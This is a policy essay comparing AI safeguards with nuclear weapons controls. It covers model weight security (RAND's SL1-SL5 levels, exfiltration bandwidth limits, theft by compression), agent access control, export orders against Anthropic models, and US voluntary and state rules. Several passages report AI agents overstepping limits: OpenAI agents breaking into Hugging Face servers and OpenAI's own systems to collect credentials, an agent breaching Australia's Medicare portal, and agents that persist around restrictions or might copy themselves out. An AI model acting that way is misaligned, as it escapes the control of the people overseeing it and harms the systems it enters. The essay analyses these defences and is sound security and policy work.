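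Most AI accidents are also far less harmful than a nuclear detonation, so a pledge would need a severity threshold, like the one nuclear engineers use for accidental yield. Each AI company rates its own incidents, and what OpenAI calls "critical" may not match any level on Anthropic's scale. Ortega (2025), whom Hatz cites, recommends that developers decide in advance which kinds of events they must report. If two governments relied on company ratings, a developer could lower its country's accident count by changing its definitions.

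Even counting incidents is difficult. In September Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and a second, which used Claude, found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. An air force doesn't need such a search to learn that one of its bombers has crashed, but an AI developer may not know about an accident for months, which would limit the value of any incident alerts between governments.

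### Whose permission counts?

American launch officers can check that an order comes from the president. AI has no equivalent authority, and each developer decides in its terms which uses of its models it permits. If "unauthorized" meant "against the developer's terms", a government would be making an international promise that private companies could rewrite at any time.

Governments can still block the use of an AI model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to shut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on national security grounds, iAfrica reported. The order was nominally aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to disable both models for all users worldwide. It complied but said publicly that it thought the government was wrong. Before the order, ordinary customers had not needed the government's permission to use the models, whereas any use of US nuclear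 weapons is forbidden until the president orders it.

Control can also be split between countries. In the British tests, a government institute ran a model built by a company in another country, with the model's usual safeguards off. The phrase "under its control" in Article 1 could refer to either government.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes its weights does so on purpose and is usually within its rights, so publication is usually neither accidental nor unauthorized. In this it resembles a launch that a head of government orders after a false warning. The nearest nuclear equivalent is giving weapons to others, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers and Article 1 does not. That comparison is loose, and Hatz, Sastry and colleagues (2024), who studied how governments might control AI through computing hardware, found no direct nuclear parallel for the spread of trained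 weights.

Publishing a model can lead to both dangers that Article 1 addressed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that anyone who downloads a model can cheaply retrain it to remove its safeguards, and that well-meaning users can weaken them by mistake. The result may be an accident-prone agent that no developer is monitoring. A license can forbid harmful uses but is hard to enforce. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that Meta's license prohibited. If so, this use was clearly unauthorized, and Meta could not take the models back.

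Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. MIRI, which wants to keep the weights of dangerous models closed, accepts that open access lets many more outside researchers study how models work and how to make them safer, and no one makes a comparable argument for distributing nuclear warheads.

The best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He estimated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

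By Raschka's estimate, someone who stole the best publicly available closed model would be about three months ahead of what anyone can download legally. Someone who stole a model its developer was holding back, as Anthropic has held back its Mythos models, would be further ahead. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is.

A duty to guard weights would therefore affect the two countries unequally. If it banned publishing weights, China would have to end a practice in which its developers lead the world, while American companies that already keep their best models closed would give up very little. If it exempted published weights, it would not cover the strongest Chinese open models. The United States would mainly be promising to protect its companies' secrets, which it wants to do anyway, partly to keep them from Chinese spies.

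In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous atomic activities. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to view AI proposals similarly if those proposals lock in one country's lead.

Washington might not accept limits on publication either. Özcan and colleagues noted signs in 2025 that the White House wanted the United States to lead in open-weight AI. They also found no common international standard for when a model is too dangerous to publish, so one company can release the kind of model that another would withhold.

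### What survives of the comparison

Hatz collects further objections to nuclear analogies. Critics argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, that software is hard to detect and monitor, and that AI changes faster than institutions can respond. They add that countries disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear weapon could do.

Hatz replies that most of the comparison's value does not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear weapons. People can use concepts from nuclear history to describe strategic competition, including how AI differs. That history includes warnings about what is unlikely to work, such as the Baruch Plan. Ambitious proposals are also easier to discuss because governments once seriously considered giving up their most powerful weapons to an international body.

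This is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but it is less useful for drafting a pledge. A pledge has to make clear which events it covers, and the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter a great deal when deciding that.

The categories pass this test for theft and for misuse by a developer's own staff, provided that the pledge covers the loss of the weights as well as their use. They also work for agents if a government accepts responsibility for accidents and requires safeguards strong enough to stop an agent that looks for ways around them. Publishing weights needs a separate agreement, because an ambiguous phrase about guarding weights would let each government believe that the other had promised something it had not.

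The two governments would also have unequal knowledge of each other's accidents. The cases described here involve American companies' models. Most are known because the companies or a British institute chose to publish them, and the Australian government revealed the Medicare breach after OpenAI had reported it. These cases are weak evidence about how Chinese agents behave, much as the American accident record was a poor guide to the Soviet one.

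## How are model weights protected from theft?

A nuclear weapon can stay locked for thirty years, but a computer has to read a model's weights every time the model answers a question. Developers therefore have to protect the weights while many machines and people are using them.

Model weights are worth stealing because a thief avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from an American policy research organization, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated cost of under half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

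### Where the weights are

During training, the weights are held in the memory of thousands of chips, and the developer regularly saves a full copy to storage in case something fails. The engineers who run those computers can usually access the weights, and some staff of the cloud company that owns the building may be able to as well.

After training, the developer makes more copies of the weights. Researchers retrain the model for particular tasks or study how it works inside, and much of the popular software for this gives them full access to the weights. Employees also use the model in their daily work. Customers usually reach it through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. They never handle the weights, but the servers that run the model for them have to be online. Sometimes another organization runs the model on its own premises, and the developer has to rely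 on that organization's physical security and staff.

Developers have long treated copies of model weights held outside the company as a risk. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models to anyone except Microsoft, its technology partner, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

### RAND's five security levels

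The RAND report is the origin of the SL1 to SL5 scale, which ranks protection by the most capable attacker it is likely to stop. Its authors interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from cracked passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets of some kind. They then listed the measures that a developer would need at each level:

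| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures added | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 26 | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | 40 | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | 40 | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 41 | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 17 | 8 |

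Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it, so SL5 includes all 164. SL5 adds the fewest new measures, but they are the hardest to implement, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve that level.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, like Carl Walske's one-in-a-million limit on nuclear accidents, which engineers could not confirm by experiment either. RAND offered the lists as a guide for security teams, not as a formal standard, so a company that announces it has reached SL3 is usually giving its own opinion.

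### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every copy of the weights gives a thief another target. Under SL2, the weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops. Under SL3, the developer keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and employees cannot make extra copies for convenience.

The Soviet Union followed a similar principle when it kept warheads in a few storage sites run by a special directorate. The directorate could find out whether a warhead was missing by counting them, but an employee can copy a file and leave the original in place. RAND therefore recommends that developers either prevent unapproved copies or regularly search their networks for them.

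For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights under an output limit, at most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. If each person with access had a one in a thousand chance per year of helping a thief, willingly or under threat, the chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year would be about 9.5% with 100 people and about 2% with 20. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to a few tens of people, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

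Developers can also require two people to approve a sensitive action. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each new copy of the full weights. This is the nuclear two-person rule applied to software, but it is weaker there than in a missile silo, where the two officers can see each other. An intruder who has taken over two employees' computers can propose a change from one and approve it from the other. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours, which gives other people time to notice and block a malicious change.

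The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) suggests enforcing approval by splitting a cryptographic secret between two people, so that neither can act alone. Some early nuclear locks worked the same way. The draft also calls for two authorized people to be present at all times in rooms that house the most sensitive systems.

### Encryption in storage and in use

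Encryption scrambles the stored file so that only someone with the right key can read it, much as a permissive action link is meant to stop a thief from detonating a stolen warhead. A warhead's lock can also limit the number of wrong guesses, but a thief with a copy of an encrypted file can make unlimited guesses, so the key has to be too long to guess. The 256-bit keys that RAND recommends from SL2 up have about 10^77 possible values, compared with 10,000 for the four-digit codes of the first nuclear locks.

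A thief is much more likely to look for the key than to guess it, so developers need to guard their keys as carefully as the weights. At SL5, RAND would allow no spare keys and no way to recover a lost one, so a copy of the weights would be permanently lost if its key were. The latest permissive action links involve a similar tradeoff, since they disable a weapon after too many wrong codes.

A chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, which exposes them to anyone who controls the machine. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the computer cannot read. According to RAND, guarding weights this way requires that the protected area withstand physical attack, that the decryption key never leave it, and that it run only approved code that releases nothing except the model's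 answers. Such chips can also produce a signed report of the software they are running, which might help outsiders check a developer's claims.

The nearest nuclear equivalent to confidential computing is the protective skin around a modern permissive action link, which keeps an intruder away from the lock's inner workings. AI chips do not yet protect their contents as well. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing in 2024 but considered it too immature for full use on AI chips. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and the commercial products are not designed to resist physical attack.

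In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also doubted that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes new hardware designed specifically to protect weights where current trusted execution environments are insufficient. New chip features take years to develop, so an AI company that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its suppliers well before then.

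### Narrow interfaces

At SL3, RAND recommends that even authorized staff be unable to read the weights directly. They would work through software that accepts only certain kinds of request. Staff who only need answers can send and receive text. Researchers retraining the model can use functions that pass data through it without revealing the weights. Those who need more freedom can run their own code, either in an environment that limits how much data comes out or on an isolated network in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

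A strong link, the safety switch in a nuclear weapon, similarly closes only in response to one unusual signal. But it only has to resist accidents, whereas an interface has to resist people who use its permitted functions in ways its designers did not expect. For example, someone could copy the whole file by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that returns a single number from it. Thiergart and colleagues warn of the same problem inside chips, where an attacker might combine several individually approved operations to leak data.

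The usual remedy is to simplify the interface. At SL4, all traffic would pass through specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding on any machine with direct access to the weights, so that researchers could run only tested and signed code there. This would slow research, and RAND's experts argued most about the measures that reduce productivity most.

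### Limits on outgoing data

A frontier model's weights take up far more space than a typical answer, which is only a few thousand characters long. A developer can exploit this difference by limiting how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored.

Suppose a model's weights consist of a trillion numbers, called parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 100-gigabit line carries 100 billion bits a second, so a thief could copy out the whole file in 80 seconds, probably before anyone had read the first alert. If the developer limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 100 days.

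The limit on how fast data can leave works best when it is built into the equipment, for instance as a slow cable, because an intruder who takes control of a computer may be able to switch off a software limit. A hardware limit would hold even if every other defense failed and nobody noticed the theft. No nuclear safeguard works quite like this, although a warhead's weight and bulk also make it hard to steal.

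A thief may not need the full file. RAND warns that models still perform reasonably well when stored at half a byte per parameter, and that in some designs even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The table shows how this changes the calculation. Its last column uses RAND's example SL4 limit of 5% of the file's size per year, or 50 gigabytes for this model.

| What the thief takes | Size | Open 100-gigabit line | Limit of 10 gigabytes a day | Limit of 50 gigabytes a year |
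|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full file | 1,000 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 100 days | 20 years |
| All parameters at half a byte | 500 gigabytes | 40 seconds | 50 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of those | 125 gigabytes | 10 seconds | 12.5 days | 2.5 years |

RAND advises developers to assume that a useful copy of the weights could be at least ten times smaller than the original. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) supports this caution, finding that compression designed for theft can greatly shorten the time needed to steal weights. It also explores defenses, such as making weights harder to compress, changing them over time and marking them so that investigators can trace a stolen copy.

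The limit also has to apply to all copies combined. If ten sites each allowed 10 gigabytes to leave per day, a thief who had broken into all of them could take a different tenth of the file from each and have the whole file in 10 days.

The main difficulty with limiting outgoing data is that customers' answers have to leave too. At about four bytes per token, a limit of 10 gigabytes a day allows 2.5 billion tokens. A service that sent 1,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million users would need 400 gigabytes a day, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could copy a one-terabyte weight file in two and a half days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views are plausible, because the limits suit a research site much better than a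 popular public service.

A developer that offers a model to the public can check that outgoing answers are what the model would have produced, which makes it harder for someone who controls a server to hide pieces of the weights in the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes such a scheme, meant to make covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing legitimate traffic, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the protected area.

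The delay needed depends on how quickly the weights lose their value. If open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones, as Sebastian Raschka estimated, a thief who needed 100 days to copy a publicly available closed model might end up with something barely better than a free download. The same delay would help less with a model withheld for its dangerous abilities, since a thief might still find it useful a year later.

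### What the limit does not stop

A rival can imitate a model without its weights by training another model on a large number of its answers, which is called distillation. Nuclear states never had this problem, because they did not sell the public access to their weapons. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three American security agencies accused six China-based companies in September 2026 of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. Limiting outgoing data offers almost no protection, because a billion tokens of answers take up only about 4 gigabytes and look like ordinary customer traffic. Developers can instead limit the number of requests per account and look for unusual patterns across many accounts.

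The ideas behind AI systems are even harder to contain than the systems' answers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation or pick up from a glance at a screen. It lists 44 ways they might leak and proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting them. Even if a developer's weights were perfectly secure, it could lose much of its lead if a few researchers shared what they know.

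An intruder inside the protected area, which might even be another model, can also use the model there without copying it. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's live systems ran code on 41 of its production servers. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and got access to hundreds of stored passwords, keys and similar credentials. An agent already works inside its developer's network, much as an employee does, and such credentials can give it access to more systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that might try to copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat, but their first draft includes no measures aimed specifically at such models.

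### Staff, suppliers and independent layers

At SL4, RAND recommends a program comparable to the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program for people with direct access to weights. At SL3, it recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with sensitive access. It also recommends that employees report worrying behavior, citing a Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest.

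Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting. Staff in the top tier would have their references interviewed and be closely monitored, and only they could enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort. But a private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government that grants security clearances, and Thiergart and colleagues do not settle whether companies will need government help. The weaknesses of nuclear screening probably apply to AI companies too.

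Suppliers are a further risk. The American government's own laboratories designed its nuclear locks, but AI developers depend on chips and software from many companies. A flaw or hidden backdoor in one widely used component could defeat several defenses at once. RAND recommends that developers eventually use only software that they wrote themselves or got from an extremely reliable source. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues recommend using two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

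Nuclear engineers use two strong links for the same reason. RAND extends the idea to the whole system with independent layers, each meant to hold even if all the others have failed. If every layer stopped nine attempts in ten, two layers would let through one attempt in 100, four would let through one in 10,000, and eight would let through one in 100 million. As with the safety mechanisms at Goldsboro, these figures hold only if nothing defeats several layers at once, and a capable spy would look for a weakness the layers share. RAND therefore wants testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system.

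### Where developers stand

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had publicly committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly the attackers covered by SL3, while others had made no public security commitments. A RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures needed at RAND's lower security levels.

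Anthropic's public account is among the more specific. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval and early limits on outgoing data, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed its own security controls for models that it rated "High". In all three documents, the companies described their own practices or plans, which is weaker evidence than an outside inspection.

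The Chinese case is different because China has embraced open-weight models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports. RAND notes that guarding copies of a file anyone can download is pointless. But a developer that plans to publish a model still has reason to protect it before release, and to protect any models it keeps private. Much less is publicly known about how Chinese developers do this.

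The most ambitious work on SL5 comes from a nonprofit task force founded in March 2025, which produced the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. Its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they may not all endorse the whole document. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. It is planning for attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

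Under the draft, the weights would sit in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections. This rules out serving ordinary customers, but the authors designed the standard mainly for a developer whose models do AI research internally. Training one model across several sites would also be hard, because each enclave would have to stay within one building and staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. The authors do not know whether training could work under these restrictions.

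### Known thefts

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND does cite leaks of the LLaMA and Mistral weights, though it treats only one of them as a clear example of a leading model leaking. Both leaks came after the developer had shared the weights with outsiders, so requiring two people to approve every internal copy would not have stopped them.

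The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that the defenses work, since a developer may not notice that someone has copied the weights. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state hacking operations they knew about had never become public. Hackers have also broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email.

The attackers that developers still cannot reliably stop are mainly states. Even a developer at SL4 could expect to stop most, but not all, of their standard operations, and a government that made a particular model its top priority would probably steal it. A developer's own government is even harder to keep out, because it may be able to use its police, courts and intelligence services on its own territory. RAND assumes a foreign thief who works in secret when it defines its security levels, and it warns that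 developers will find security much harder in a country whose intelligence services operate against targets at home.

In 1971, American safeguards against unauthorized nuclear use were mainly meant to stop rogue officers, terrorists and careless allies. For American model weights, the most capable likely thief is the Chinese government, and Chinese developers have similar reason to worry about American intelligence. If the two governments promised to improve their safeguards on weights, each would partly be promising to keep out the other's spies. Unless they also promised to stop spying, each could keep that promise while still trying to steal the other's weights.

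## Who controls access to frontier models, and can governments enforce the rules?

Encryption and limits on outbound bandwidth help prevent a model's weights from being copied out, but they don't control how authorized people, or the agents they start, use the model. A government that promised to prevent accidental and unauthorized use would also need some control over those people. Most of them work for private companies, so each government can promise only what it can make those companies do.

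### Unreleased models and internal agents

A new model usually stays inside the company for weeks or months before customers can use it, and it may have fewer restrictions during that time than after its release. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

Developers have to decide separately who may copy the weights and who may only send the model requests. RAND would limit copying to about 20 people, but almost everyone in an AI company has some use for sending requests, so many more people have that permission. Because every request goes through the developer's servers, the developer can log who sent it, which model answered and what the model did next. But logging alone doesn't prevent harmful actions. OpenAI and Anthropic both found some of their agents' worst actions weeks or months later,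 in records they already had.

An agent needs its own limits because it acts faster than anyone can review its actions. The usual starting point is to give it only the accounts, files and network connections that its task requires, which engineers call the principle of least privilege. An agent collecting figures on medical spending, for example, might be allowed only to read certain public websites.

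Human approval is a further safeguard, but it is slow. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 15 seconds to check each, the checking takes more than eight hours a day. A developer can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or submitting a form to an outside body, but then someone has to decide in advance which actions those are.

The remaining limit is the ability to stop an agent. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI introduced tools that alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). An agent that acts every two seconds could take 900 actions in half an hour, so such a pause limits the damage but does not prevent it. Anthropic's equivalent tries to block the action. Anthropic has also cut off most outbound internet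 traffic from its computing clusters by default, which works even if the monitor misses something.

In 1962 John McNaughton distinguished safeguards that forbid an action ("you may not") from those that prevent it ("you can not"). Least privilege is of the second kind. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is closer to the first, because it concerns how a model should behave. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document that Microsoft wants to use in developing models from 2027. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) links it to wider industry concern about controlling future systems. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026), the main rules are that human control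 ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, that a model must accept shutdown, and that it must fail at a task rather than work around a restriction.

The last rule targets what Anthropic calls persistence. If training could reliably instill this rule, it would prevent many accidents like those of 2026. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a model that has learned a rule may still break it, just as a trained missile officer may. A developer that used only the code would be relying on training, as the Air Force did with its Minuteman crews before 1977.

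### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026 Anthropic added a rule that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in full in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check the results.

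Anthropic announced the rule together with other measures. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, partly to protect their weights better. It also paused general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

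Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants companies to stop rather than slow down, called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of waiting periods using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the lower end of what Amodei proposes for the whole industry, delays it by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

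These figures depend on a speculative forecast, and they measure only delay. The wait also gives the company two weeks to test a model before using it to help build the next one, when a hidden fault might carry over. The benefit of this testing depends on what the testers can find in that time.

The wait is also a self-judging promise, like Article 1. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, when training has ended and which research aims at better capabilities. A researcher who uses the new model to speed up a data-processing program could be breaking the rule, depending on what the program is for. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They would be better placed than anyone else outside the company to notice a breach.

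### Staged release and vetted customers

Developers have restricted outside access to their models since at least 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in successively larger versions and called this a "staged release". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, traces the practice from GPT-2 to the current system of tiers, in which vetted customers get models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, for example, is for people who defend computer systems.

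On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions with different access rules. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone, but added classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look like help with a cyberattack.

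A permissive action link unlocks a weapon for anyone with the right code, whatever that person plans to do. A classifier instead estimates whether a request is harmful, and it can be wrong. Suppose that 100 requests in every million are attempts at an attack, and that a classifier catches 99% of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless requests. It would stop 99 attempts but also block about 10,000 harmless requests, so about 99% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

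Anthropic deliberately accepted many such mistakes. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, which the company made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This is a commercial version of the "Always/Never" problem in nuclear engineering. A wider margin makes misuse harder but the product worse, and customers complained. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate successful jailbreaks.

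One weakness of vetting customers is that people outside the company cannot easily challenge its decisions. RUSI asks who sets the access tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse rejected applicants have. Some security researchers said, publicly or to RUSI's analysts, that they did not understand what kind of access they had received. Nuclear forces do not face this complaint because nobody has a commercial or scientific claim to a warhead.

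### What the Commerce Department ordered in June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could have access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer.

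Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The letter cited the broader danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

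*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' positions on how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called it serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its product before safety. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known software weaknesses. It later reported that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack from the Amazon report. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is correct, the order kept from Chinese intelligence only what China already had.

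The letter rested on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it tell a company that a particular export needs a license, because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern.

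The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. Earlier such letters had mostly stopped sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

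The department's power to do this is doubtful. Export law fits model weights fairly well, because someone who receives them has received the technology. But customers used Fable 5 by sending requests to Anthropic's servers, without receiving the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The military intelligence rule also applies only to specific countries, whereas the letter covered all countries.

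Anthropic chose to negotiate, so no court settled the point in its case, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada did sue. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

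The order shows that the American government can cut off the public from a frontier model within hours, without a new law. But the power is blunt, since a rule about foreigners cut off the American public too. A license requirement for foreigners also would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from running Mythos 5 internally, and most known agent accidents happened in internal use or testing. Export control is therefore better suited to preventing unauthorized use from abroad than accidents at home.

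### Voluntary arrangements

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a gentler executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing.

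The White House had its AI model evaluation framework ready by early August but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Only a select group of companies knew the details, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A government will struggle to convince other governments that its safeguards are good if they cannot read the rules.

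It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process the order sets out, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through the review by other departments that an ordinary license application receives. OpenAI needed no such letter to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which it did at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

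On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "police yourselves". Like Article 1, the accord leaves those who make the promises to judge whether they have kept them. But here they are companies, and the government promises nothing.

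### American statutes

The binding American rules on safeguards come from the states. The most important is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against theft by insiders or outsiders, and the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the people supervising it.

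SB 53 lets each developer decide what its own safeguards should be, much as the Article 1 pledge leaves that decision to each party. But SB 53 is stronger because the developer has to publish its choices, and California's attorney general can sue if it does not follow them. A developer could still comply by publishing a modest framework and following it.

Under the incident rules, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted. If it had, OpenAI would have missed the deadline, because it emailed the Australian agency 29 days after its security team recorded the breach.

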